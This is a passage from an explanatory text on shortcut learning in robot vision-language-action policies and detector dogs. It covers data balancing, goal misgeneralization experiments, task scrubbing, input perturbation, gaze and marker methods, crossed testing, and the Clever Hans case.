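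Then they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success on crossed trials fell to zero. Identifying one of ten tasks takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. With five tasks per viewpoint, the viewpoint provided 1 of those bits. With one task per viewpoint, it provided all 3.3, so the task could be identified from the viewpoint alone, even though the data was more varied. A developer who moves the camera whenever a new task begins, to add variety, creates the same shortcut.

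Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit for collections that overlap, which drops to zero once both contain all the same objects and viewpoints. This limit is wrong when the proportions differ. Suppose one collection shows a cup in 90 percent of its recordings and uses the left camera in 90 percent, while the other shows a bowl in 90 percent and uses the right camera in 90 percent, with object and camera independent inside each collection. All four combinations occur in both. But when the collections are pooled, 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of recordings pair the cup with the left camera or the bowl with the right, and the camera still gives 0.32 bits of information about the object. The trainer therefore has to count how often each combination occurs, not just check that they all do.

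### How many exceptions are enough?

Recording every combination equally often can take a lot of work, so it helps to know how few exceptions a learner needs. Much of the early evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

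A character that only runs right will often touch the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program trained in the original way got the coin in 59 percent of 50,000 changed levels, but a program that moved right and jumped at random did only 3.6 percentage points worse. The trained program's small lead may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Because of these accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues also measured how often a program would hit an invisible coin.

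How widely the goal object has to be spread during training also varies between tasks. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to teach the program to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, the program kept heading for that corner until Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a much larger region.

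Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that broke the usual pattern in three maze tasks. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1 percent of levels was enough. The program needed exceptions in about 10 percent of levels when the cheese was usually in a corner, and also in a task where it had to collect keys to open chests but tended to collect far more keys than it could use.

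The accuracy formula gives one reason for a threshold. A policy that always follows the irrelevant cue loses only 1 − ρ of its score, where ρ is how often the cue is right. If 1 percent of levels are exceptions and training stops within 1 percent of the best possible score, it can end with a policy that always follows the cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training can end this way, but which policy it actually finds depends on the learner.

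These programs practiced on enormous numbers of levels, and a learner is slow to unlearn a false cue when exceptions are rare, as the jacket example showed. In a set of 200 robot demonstrations, 2 percent is only four recordings, so relying on them would be risky.

A trainer can also find the exceptions that the program handles badly and repeat them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that estimate how far the program falls short of the best possible score on each level, then repeat the levels with the largest shortfall. When 1 percent of the levels in the corner maze were exceptions, all the methods produced programs that went to the cheese, while ordinary training did not. The methods needed an exception to occur before they could repeat it, unless they could also edit levels to create one. In the task with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated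 the best possible score poorly. With a robot, a trainer can similarly train on part of the budget, find the combinations in which the arm goes wrong, and record more of those.

### More rooms or more repetitions?

Besides breaking the link between cues, training data needs to cover varied settings, because a policy trained in a single room may fail in a second one even if the room never indicated the task. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured this with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. For each task, demonstrators used a hand-held gripper to record demonstrations in up to 32 places, each with a different object. The trained policies then worked in eight new places with new objects.

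Collecting demonstrations in more places steadily improved the results, but with 8, 16 or 32 places, collecting more than about 50 in each did not improve them further. Policies trained on 50 demonstrations from each of 32 places succeeded in 85 to 92.5 percent of trials on four tasks, including pouring water and unplugging a charger.

Further gains require many more places. For arranging a computer mouse on its pad, the study's fitted curve predicts that raising the average score from about 0.93 with 32 places to 0.99 would take 1,191 places. At that rate, halving the gap to a perfect score takes nearly four times as many places. The curve is based on only six points, so this is a rough guide.

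The study recommends using as many places as possible, with one object in each. This is sound advice for its policies, because each performed a single task and the place could not indicate a different one. For a policy that has to choose between tasks, using one object per place would repeat the mistake of using one viewpoint per task, because the place could then indicate which task to perform.

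Later studies mostly found that adding new places helps more than repeating demonstrations in the same ones. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) kept the number of demonstrations at 1,000 and found that success at stacking cups in 100 new scenes rose steadily as the number of simulated training scenes increased from 10 to 1,000. *RoboCasa365* (2026) compared training in 5, 25 and 2,500 simulated kitchens. Training in more kitchens clearly improved performance in new ones, and the advantage remained after further training in the new kitchens. The gains can be slow, however. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), increasing the number of simulated environments from 100 to 10,000 raised success with a changed camera perspective from 27 to 43 percent.

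Experiments in real homes gave similar results. *π0.5* (2025) describes a policy tested only in homes absent from its training data, including three real ones. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the experiments in which performance in new places depended on the variety of training scenes. The kind of variety also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), robots practicing by trial and error improved on new tasks as the number of training tasks grew, but only when those tasks required different solutions.

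A dataset can cover many places without varying the tasks done in each kind of place. Amirian and colleagues collected 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people who wore cameras while doing their own work in more than 15,000 settings, far more variety than any robot laboratory can offer. But watchmakers repair watches at a watchmaker's bench and bricklayers lay bricks on building sites, so the place predicts much of the task. This is harmless as long as robots do the usual work in each place, but it could cause trouble when someone asks for something unusual there.

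### Varying odors for dogs

Dog trainers vary their samples for the same reason. The dogs that apparently memorized individual prostate cancer samples could rely on that shortcut as long as trainers reused the samples. Moser, Bizo and Brown (2019), in *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs*, point out that repeated training on one odor also narrows the range of similar odors an animal responds to. Presenting fifty samples once each is therefore probably better than presenting five ten times each, and the trainer should keep some samples back for testing.

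Moser and colleagues describe two small experiments in which training on varied mixtures helped dogs detect a substance in new mixtures. In the first, two dogs that had trained on ten herb mixtures containing chamomile recognized chamomile in new mixtures better than three dogs that had trained on chamomile alone. In the second, four dogs learned to detect ammonium nitrate or hydrogen peroxide, ingredients of homemade explosives, and did better on new mixtures after training with several mixtures than after training with the pure ingredient. The varied training took longer in both experiments.

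A later experiment found no benefit from training on more forms of a substance. Dorman, Foster and Lazarowski (2021), in *Training with Multiple Structurally Related Odorants Fails to Improve Generalization*, trained five dogs on two forms of ammonium nitrate and five on six forms, including powders, pellets and fertilizers. The dogs then had to choose between ammonium nitrate mixed with aluminum flakes and aluminum flakes alone. Dogs trained on two forms chose correctly in 56 percent of trials and dogs trained on six forms in 54 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

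The type of variety may explain the difference. The six forms differed mainly in source, texture and purity, and none contained aluminum. The dogs in the other two experiments had practiced finding their target inside changing mixtures, which is what the test required. This experiment was also a weak test of variety, because the dogs struggled even with familiar odors and so had little chance of showing that they could recognize a new one. They had to score at least 80 percent on the training odors to enter the final stage, but scored only about 63 percent on those odors during it.

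The order of training can matter even when the odors are the same. In *Effects of training paradigm on dogs' (Canis familiaris) acquisition and generalization*, Kane, Cupp and colleagues (2025) trained 22 dogs on eight explosives from four classes. One group learned the odors one at a time, another began with a blend of four, and the third worked with four separate odors in each session. All three groups took about equally long to learn the eight odors.

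Afterward, the third group detected 72 percent of new TNT varieties, compared with 25 to 28 percent for the other two. The mixed sessions may have helped because a dog that meets several odors in one session can't succeed by searching for whatever smell has been rewarded that day. The third group also gave more false alarms, 7 percent compared with 2 and 4 percent for the others. That increase is too small to explain the difference in detections, but it could matter at a busy checkpoint. Dogs in the third group still missed many new varieties of plastic explosive and detonating cord.

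There is less evidence about varying handlers and places. In the experiment with tiger droppings, the stranger took over only after training had ended, so we can't tell whether using several handlers from the start would have prevented the drop. The experiments on the empty path suggest that visiting many places isn't enough, because a dog can learn which ones never contain a target. Trainers need to run searches both with and without a target in each place.

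An unfamiliar place does not necessarily cause failure by itself. When Aviles-Rosa and colleagues laid isolated bags in an open field, an unusual scene for the dogs, all seven found their usual 30-gram sample. The dogs also improved quickly when they practiced with the large quantity they had missed. Three of the seven found the 13-kilogram bag on the first rewarded trial, five on the second and six on the third. Every trial used the same bag, so some dogs may have learned to recognize it.

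Based on these results, Ana should keep the handler, room, gloves and container type the same for targets and blanks within a session, then change them all between sessions so that the dog doesn't come to need any of them. Some sessions in every room should contain no target.

### A plan for 200 demonstrations

The same arrangement works for a robot. Suppose a trainer wants an arm to pick up a cup, a bowl, a spoon or a sponge on request, anywhere in an office building, and can collect 200 demonstrations to train a pretrained VLA. A *setting* is one combination of table, camera position, lighting and operator that stays fixed during recording. The table below compares three ways to allocate the demonstrations.

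| Schedule | Settings | Demonstrations per setting | Bits the setting reveals about the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each object in one setting of its own | 4 | 50 | 2 |
| Each object in ten settings of its own | 40 | 5 | 2 |
| All four objects in every setting | 12 | 16 | 0 |

Identifying one of four objects takes 2 bits, so the first two schedules fully reveal the object. The second schedule has more than three times as many settings as the third, but it still allows the shortcut.

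In the third schedule, all four objects lie on the table during every demonstration. They occupy four marked places in a row, and the trainer uses four layouts in each setting:

| Layout | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup | Bowl | Sponge | Spoon |
| 2 | Bowl | Spoon | Cup | Sponge |
| 3 | Spoon | Sponge | Bowl | Cup |
| 4 | Sponge | Cup | Spoon | Bowl |

For each layout, the trainer records a demonstration of each of the four instructions, returning the objects to their starting places in between. Nearly the same opening image then leads to four different movements, and only the instruction indicates which one is right. Across the layouts, each object occupies each place once and stands immediately to the left of every other object once, so the policy can't find the cup by looking beside the bowl.

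Four layouts with four instructions make 16 demonstrations per setting, and 12 settings make 192. The other eight demonstrations can replace failed recordings, which the trainer should repeat at once in the same layout. Discarding failures without replacing them would unbalance the data, because recordings with a thin spoon on a dark table may fail more often than those with a cup. If the spare demonstrations run out, it's better to drop a whole setting than to leave gaps in several.

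A scratch on the table, a poster on the wall, or anything else that stays fixed within a setting can't indicate the object, even if nobody thought to list it. Things that change during recording need more care. The trainer should randomize the order of the instructions, so that the cup doesn't always come first, when the light is brightest. The operator should put the arm in a random starting pose before learning which object comes next. One operator should record all four objects in a setting, and different operators should take different settings.

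Three rooms with four arrangements of camera, lamps and tablecloth in each would provide the 12 settings, if the robot will face that kind of variation when it is used. If moving the equipment is quick, the trainer can instead use 50 settings with one layout each, which comes to exactly 200. The results with a fixed number of demonstrations favor this version. If each move takes half a day, the 12 settings are more realistic.

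The plan gives each object only 48 demonstrations, far fewer than the 1,600 per task that produced the success rates of around 90 percent. A pretrained policy may need fewer than 1,600, since π0 learned to handle the two bags from 20 demonstrations each, but the arm will probably still drop things. More demonstrations can improve a weak grasp, though they would not have helped the arm in the first schedule choose the right object.

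Suppose the trainer has already made 50 recordings of the cup from the left camera and 50 of the bowl from the right, and can make 100 more. Recording the cup 50 times from the right and the bowl 50 times from the left would reduce the mutual information between object and camera to zero. Recording a spoon 50 times from each side instead would leave half a bit. The trainer should therefore record the missing combinations if the cup and the bowl are still available, and use a third object only if they are not.

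## Changing the training method when the data cannot be changed

Sometimes a developer cannot record the missing combinations because the objects are gone or another laboratory made the recordings. The developer can still add synthetic views or swap objects in the images, or keep the recordings as they are and change how the policy learns from them. Changing the training method is promising only if the shortcut comes partly from the learner. Xing and colleagues traced shortcuts to the data's low variety and its division into separate collections. But in October 2026, Gerigk and colleagues reported that among VLAs trained on the same recordings, some took the shortcut almost every time and one never did.

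They used a small version of Xing's LIBERO test, with two tasks, each with its own camera angle. They counted a crossed trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl position when it first closed. When the camera angles were furthest apart, π0 took the shortcut in 99 percent of crossed trials and π0.5 took it in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, never took it.

To find out why, Gerigk and colleagues replaced the image-and-text model inside SmolVLA and kept the rest of its design. The variant with PaliGemma, the model inside π0, took the shortcut most often. The variant with Qwen2.5-VL also took it often and seldom succeeded, although Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark score of the image-and-text models they tried. Neither size nor general benchmark score therefore predicted which policy would follow the camera.

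Earlier training on robot data also affected whether the model took the shortcut. In a second simulator, where the background color indicated the task, SmolVLA again never took the shortcut. A version with the same image-and-text model but an action part that started from random weights took it in every crossed trial.

SmolVLA still did poorly on crossed trials, completing only 10 percent of them in the camera test. On a physical robot, where both the color of a cup and a towel in the background indicated the task, it took the shortcut in 27.5 percent of crossed trials. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction in tests for *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, SmolVLA also followed the scene instead of the new instruction. A developer who picks a model because it resisted one shortcut therefore has to test it for others.

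Both sides of the dispute are partly right. The recordings determine whether a shortcut can succeed in training, but the learner's design and earlier training influence whether it learns the shortcut.

### How strongly the image pulls

Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to estimate a model's tendency to take a shortcut without running the robot. Inside a VLA, the image and the instruction become lists of numbers, from which the last layers compute the movement. Let h(x) be the list just before the movement, in situation x. They averaged h over the first moments of the recordings for each trained pairing. For a crossed situation, c_task is the average for the trained pairing with the same instruction, and c_cue is the average for the one with the same camera. The *action margin* is

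m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) ÷ ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

where ‖ ‖ means distance. Suppose the two averages are 10 units apart, and a crossed situation lies 2 units from c_task and 9 from c_cue. Its margin is (2 − 9)/10 = −0.7, so the policy is probably following the instruction. If the two distances were the other way round, the margin would be +0.7, a sign that it is following the camera.

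This requires only the first images from one task's existing recordings and the other task's instruction, though both instructions must make sense in both scenes. Across 21 combinations of seven models and three sizes of camera gap, ranking by action margin closely matched ranking by shortcut rate, with a Kendall correlation of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement). All 21 came from the same pair of tasks and the same kind of cue, so the action margin is best used for deciding which models to test first.

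Gerigk and colleagues also used the action margin to help locate the shortcut inside the models. One layer at a time, they blocked the action part from reading the image, the instruction or another input, and recorded how the margin changed. Blocking the image in early layers generally moved the margin toward the instruction, so the shortcut was entering through the image there. In later layers, the instruction could pull the movement back toward the right task. This correction was strongest in SmolVLA and weak or reversed in the models that took shortcuts.

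### Task scrubbing

These results suggested a training method that would make the image a less convenient guide to the task. Gerigk and colleagues call it *task scrubbing*. It adds a small network, the classifier, to ordinary imitation learning:

1. The developer labels each recording with its task.
2. The classifier receives the average of the policy's image features, without the instruction, and guesses the task.
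3. Training adjusts the classifier so that it guesses better.
4. Training adjusts the layers that produce the image features in the opposite direction, so that the classifier guesses worse.
5. The whole policy learns to predict the demonstrator's actions as usual.

The combined error is

L = L_action + w L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets how much it counts. If φ stands for the classifier's weights, θ for the weights of the image layers and η for the step size, the two updates are

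Δφ = −ηw∇L_task

Δθ = −η(∇L_action − w∇L_task).

The minus sign before w in the second line reverses the gradient, so training adjusts the image layers to raise the classifier's error while adjusting the classifier to lower it. If a model normally keeps its image layers fixed, as SmolVLA does, the developer has to add a small trainable layer for the reversed gradient to act on.

Scrubbing doesn't remove the cue from the image features. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterward could still identify the task from those features. Gerigk and colleagues think the features kept changing while the policy was learning, which made the instruction the more stable cue. This resembles relative validity in animals, where a cue loses control of behavior because another cue predicts the outcome better.

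The table shows percentages before and after scrubbing. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older image-and-text model.

| Test and model | Success on crossed trials | Shortcut rate | Success on trained pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle, SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| Camera angle, π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| Camera angle, π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| Background color, SmolVLA | 5 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 95 |
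| Background color, π0 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| Background color, π0.5 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |
| Physical robot, cup color and towel, SmolVLA | 47.5 → 92.5 | 27.5 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |
| Physical robot, cup color and towel, SmolVLA-V1 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |

Scrubbing worked very well on the physical robot, but each condition had only one training run. It was least reliable for π0.5. In the camera test, it removed most or all of the shortcut in two of three training runs, but in the third the shortcut persisted in about 90 percent of crossed trials. Success on the trained pairings also fell by 21 points in one simulator and 40 in the other.

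SmolVLA improved greatly in both simulators even though its shortcut rate was already zero. It may have depended on the familiar pairing in a way the shortcut rate doesn't measure. For example, it may have headed for the right place but needed the usual view to grasp the bowl.

Scrubbing needs a task label for every recording, which is usually easy to provide. It also needs a good value for w, and the values that worked ranged from 0.175 to 12. Gerigk and colleagues chose each value by its success on crossed trials, so their results are probably somewhat better than a first attempt would produce. A developer who can't run crossed trials doesn't yet have a reliable way to choose w.

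They tested scrubbing only on two tasks at a time. With many tasks, some of the differences between images will matter. For instance, an open drawer may appear only in recordings of closing it. The classifier would use the open drawer to identify the task, so scrubbing could make it harder for the policy to tell that the drawer is open.

Gerigk and colleagues tried a simpler change that was less effective. They penalized the action part for attending to the image at all. With this penalty, the instruction accounted for more than 90 percent of the measured influence on the choice of task, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68 percent of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79 percent. A change in a policy's attention therefore doesn't prove that the shortcut has gone.

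### Disturbing the input during training

Another approach changes or hides parts of the input during training to make the irrelevant cue unreliable. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) studied an early version with policies that imitate players of Atari games. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, a policy trained on the full screen averaged 3 points. Covering the score display lowered its average to −16. A policy trained with the display covered averaged about 16 whether the display was covered or visible, so the first policy relied on the displayed score.

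This method hides whole objects at random, so nobody has to know that the score display is the problem. First, a network learns to compress each screen into a grid and give each cell one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles, tend to get the same code or a similar one. Then, at each training step, the program selects each code with a probability of one half and hides all the cells that have it.

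Hiding each cell independently would be much less effective. Suppose the score covers four cells and each is hidden half the time. All four would be hidden together on only one step in 16, and on the other steps the policy could still read part of the score. If the four cells share a code, they are hidden together, so the whole score disappears on half the steps.

The jacket example shows what this kind of training can achieve. Suppose it hides the object and the jacket independently, each half the time, and doubles a cue's input when it is present to keep the average the same. The average squared error is then

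(1 − V(object) − V(jacket))² + V(object)² + V(jacket)².

With random hiding, the training error is smallest when both cues have a strength of ⅓, however noticeable each cue is. Removing the jacket then leaves half of the response instead of a quarter. Random hiding therefore spreads control evenly over the cues but doesn't select the right one.

Park and colleagues tested the method on 27 games with the demonstrator's previous action displayed on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, the average score rose from 73 to 106. Hiding single cells instead gave an average of 79. The median rose only from 44 to 51, so a few games account for much of the gain in the average. In a driving simulator, the success rate for navigating a route rose from 17 to 36 percent. Using the method doesn't require knowing what the cue is, but it works only on images, and only if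 the compression separates the cue from what matters.

PerturBot, by Liu and colleagues, instead targets particular shortcuts with three changes. The first adds distractors to the wrist camera's images, as they did for π0.5. The second deals with words. A policy that has only ever picked up a bowl may grasp it when told to push it, because the word "bowl" always came with the same action. The third deals with movements. Because every successful demonstration lifts the arm after closing the gripper, a policy may lift even when the gripper has closed on nothing.

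An image-and-text model rewrites the instructions in more detail, naming the hand, the operation, the object and where to grasp it. Liu and colleagues also add recordings of failed attempts and random motion, cut into short segments. Each segment is labeled with what the arm actually did, such as moving left and opening the empty gripper. The table shows the results on a physical robot, which was tested on 50 layouts to measure success and in 50 trials for each shortcut.

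| Training of π0.5 | Success | Reached for a distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Noise and random blanking | 44% | 60% | 82% |
| Added distractors | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| Detailed instructions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| Relabeled segments | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| All three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |

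With 50 layouts, the individual changes are hard to tell apart by success rate, but each shortcut clearly weakened under the changes meant to reduce it. More demonstrations of the same kind barely affected either shortcut. In a simulator, π0.5 trained only in tidy scenes succeeded in 46 percent of trials in randomly altered scenes. With all three changes, it succeeded in 58 percent.

These methods require more knowledge than random hiding, because the developer has to know where the target is and how the arm will approach it. When Liu and colleagues put distractors anywhere in the image, success fell to 40 percent, because a distractor in the arm's path makes the recorded movement wrong. The team also needed recordings of failures, which many laboratories throw away. Relabeling can't supply an action that nobody recorded. If no recording shows the gripper reopening and trying again after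 an empty grasp, the policy has no example of how to recover.

Liu and colleagues also measure whether a policy still uses the input they disturbed. Some edits to an input should leave the action alone, and others should change it by a known amount. If R is the unwanted response and S is the share of the wanted change that occurs, their score is

2S(1 − R) ÷ (S + 1 − R).

A policy that ignores the wrist camera has R = 0 but also S = 0, so its score is zero. The score ranked 36 trained policies by their shortcut failures better than task success did, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.31. Computing the score requires no robot trials, but someone has to decide which edits should matter.

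### Having a person show what matters

Demonstrators know why they reach for a cup, but ordinary recordings don't include the reason. Several methods record some of this information during the demonstration, so they can't repair a finished dataset by themselves, but they can help when a laboratory can make a few new recordings.

One source is the demonstrator's gaze. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked people's eyes while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator. For each frame, their program draws a blurred spot where the person was looking. It adds fainter spots for the frames just before and after, because people remember what they have seen and look ahead to what they will need. The result is a mask, g. The policy has its own map, ĝ, which shows where its image layers respond most. The training error becomes

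L = L_action + λ × average of (ĝ − g)²,

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. The policy needs no eye tracker after training.

In 15 Atari games, the method raised scores by an average of 13 percent over ordinary imitation, as did the object-hiding method of Park and colleagues. When the previous action was displayed on the screen, the method raised scores by 27 percent, object hiding by 11 percent, and the two combined by 29 percent. In the driving simulator, the method improved performance by about 8 percent on both familiar and new routes. In the two games where Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied the amount of gaze data, the method still did reasonably well with only 20 percent of it. A developer could therefore mix a few new recordings that include gaze with many old ones that don't.

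The method assumes that the demonstrator doesn't look at the irrelevant cue. This is reasonable for a digit in the corner of a game screen, but drivers do look at their dashboards. Gaze data also doesn't show which property of an object matters. If the policy has learned to choose the movement by a cup's color, showing it that people look at the cup won't help. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that their method isn't designed to stop a policy from copying past actions.

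In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) extended the use of human gaze to physical robots. They recorded 12,000 demonstrations by 20 people, tracking their gaze as they watched the robot's camera images on a screen. Training π0.5 to match their gaze raised average success on 18 tasks from 48.1 to 58.6 percent. That is ordinary task success, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model relying less on shortcuts.

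*Gaze Prompts* (2026) describes a version of π0 that sees a person's gaze point drawn on the camera image while it runs. Removing the green backdrop used in training lowered its success rate at stacking bowls from 72 to 66 percent, and ordinary π0's from 38 to 22 percent. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) instead uses an image-and-text model to mark the important objects in existing recordings, but the model may choose the wrong ones.

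Physical markers show what matters more explicitly than gaze does. In *RECON*, Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues attached a small radio tracker to whatever mattered for the task. They trained the policy to predict the demonstrator's actions while keeping enough information in its internal features to reconstruct the tracker's position. In one task, a robot arm learned to drop toast on a blue plate while a red bowl stood nearby. After four demonstrations, an ordinary policy used the positions of both the plate and the bowl, and it failed when the bowl moved. The policy trained with the tracker delivered the toast accurately without the tracker present.

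Each demonstration took about 17 seconds, and attaching the tracker took about two. Including four seconds of moving the bowl around, the four demonstrations took 75 seconds instead of 66. The ordinary policy needed more than six demonstrations, about 100 seconds, to perform as well. In a simulation, trackers with moderate errors still helped, but tracking a randomly chosen object made the policy worse than using no tracker.

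Some information, such as whether a light is on, is hard to mark with a tracker, so *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) combines printed markers with speech. The demonstrator says "pick up the cup", a program finds the cup in the image, and everything except the named or marked objects is blacked out. The policy first learns from the blacked-out images and the marker positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so that the robot can work without markers or speech.

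The blacking out matters because, if a bowl always stands beside the cup, a network could otherwise work out the marker's position from the bowl. In the second stage the bowl is visible again, so in principle this shortcut could return. The best protection is to film the objects in new arrangements without demonstrating the task, as Dai and colleagues did for some tasks and Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues did with the bowl. Markers don't remove the need for data in which the cues vary independently, but they make such data much easier to collect.

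Dai and colleagues tested their method with irrelevant objects placed to mislead the robot. For instance, a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press during training, but not during the test. The method beat both competing methods on all four physical tasks. They also gave ten people five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. People made about nine demonstrations with markers and speech, or 11 without. For equal teaching time, policies trained with markers and speech succeeded in more than 77 percent of trials, compared with about 40 percent for policies trained without them. Eight of the ten people had dealt with robots before, so beginners might find the markers harder to use.

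In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey tried to avoid this extra work. Their policy learns weights that shrink any input contributing little to the prediction of the demonstrator's actions. It needs no labels, but it does need a scene description that already separates the objects. The method can remove clutter that never helped the prediction, but it can't be relied on to remove an irrelevant cue that predicted every action perfectly, because that cue would look as useful as the intended one.

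### Choosing a method

None of these methods can identify a cue that nobody suspected. Scrubbing and object hiding can weaken such a cue's influence, but the developer won't know whether another cue remains. Other methods need even more information. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) points out that training on the worst-performing group of examples, a common remedy for image classifiers, requires labels that show which examples each shortcut affects.

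Success against one shortcut is also weak evidence that the same method will work against another. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several shortcuts, including copying actions and relying on the camera angle, and concludes that each has needed its own fix and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general alternative is to have an expert correct the robot during its own attempts, which is expensive. The table is therefore organized by suspected problem.

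| Situation | Method | What the developer needs first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera or background gives away the task, and the instruction should decide | Task scrubbing | Task labels, trainable image layers and some crossed trials to set w | The shortcut survives some training runs, or familiar tasks get worse |
| The arm reaches for whatever is close to the wrist camera | Added distractors | The target's position and the arm's path | A badly placed distractor makes the recorded movement wrong |
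| The arm carries on after a failed grasp | Relabeled segments | Recordings of failures | The policy still can't recover if nobody recorded a recovery |
| Some object on the screen is misleading, but nobody knows which | Object hiding | Images in which a program can separate the objects | The irrelevant cue keeps part of its control |
| The operator can make new recordings and looks only at what matters | Gaze | An eye tracker during some demonstrations | The cue is part of the object the operator looks at |
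| There is time for only a few new demonstrations | Markers, with or without speech | Someone who knows which objects matter | The policy locates the marked object by its neighbor |

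## Testing which cue is in control

Even a sound training method can leave a shortcut in place, as task scrubbing did in one of π0.5's three training runs, so every trained learner needs its own test. The steps work best in this order: the trainer tests the learner under training conditions, changes one suspected cue at a time, runs the crossed test, removes the intended cue, and examines the errors. The table shows the first four steps for the robot arm that learned to pick up a cup at a wooden table and a bowl at a white one. Both objects are within reach in every trial.

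| Step | Example | A policy that follows the instruction | A policy that follows the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | "Pick up the cup", wooden table | Takes the cup | Takes the cup |
| One change | "Pick up the cup", new blue table | Takes the cup | Unpredictable |
| Crossed test | "Pick up the cup", white table | Takes the cup | Takes the bowl |
| No intended cue | No instruction, wooden table | Unpredictable | Takes the cup |

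The first step provides a baseline. If a policy seldom succeeds, its success rate can't fall far, so a small drop after a change means little. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) therefore averaged the effects of its changes only over tasks in which the policy had succeeded at least 10 percent of the time before the change.

In the second step, it is easy to change two things by accident. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, one at a time, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. But according to *Flex-π* (2026), its released code built the instruction from the name of the test file, so in a camera test the policy also received camera codes after the usual words. If the policy failed, the codes might have been the cause. *ELMO* (2026) describes the same fault and a correction that restores the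 training instruction.

If performance drops after a single change, the change matters, but the drop may occur only because the blue table makes the image unfamiliar. The crossed test avoids this problem because it uses familiar cues and changes only how they are paired.

Removing the intended cue shows how well the learner can do with only the other cues. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of LIBERO tasks and clearly worse only on the long ones. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction with random letters, and the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they took the salad dressing away, the arm reached for the spot where it usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing.

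These results do not prove that the policies would ignore an instruction if given one. Without an instruction, the usual task for that scene is a reasonable guess, and nobody had trained the policies to stay still. Fei and colleagues therefore also changed the goal. In a scene where the policy had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, they told it to pick up the tomato sauce, which was also there. Success fell almost to zero in such tests, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but pairing the tests is still a good design, because the second checks whether a policy follows an instruction that conflicts with the usual task for the scene.

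### Blind tests

A learner may also get the answer from someone present at the test. Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Von Osten asked him questions in speech and writing, and Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian, a circus manager, several schoolteachers and the director of the Berlin zoo, found no trickery. The commission was probably right, since von Osten does not seem to have known that he was helping Hans.

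The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then kept spectators away, had other people ask the questions, used blinders to control whether Hans could see the questioner, and compared questioners who knew the answer with those who did not. Hans could answer strangers, which ruled out a secret code with his owner. But he was reliably right only when the questioner knew the answer and he could see the questioner. He answered 50 of 56 questions correctly (89 percent) when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 (6 percent) when he could not.

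Pfungst found that questioners grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed at the last one. He also played the horse's part, tapping out numbers people were thinking of, and often saw their heads jerk slightly upward at the final tap.

Comparing informed and uninformed questioners is especially useful. A horse might fail in blinders because it can't see the cue or because the blinders upset it. With an uninformed questioner, the horse still sees a person asking a question, but that person's movements no longer reveal the answer.

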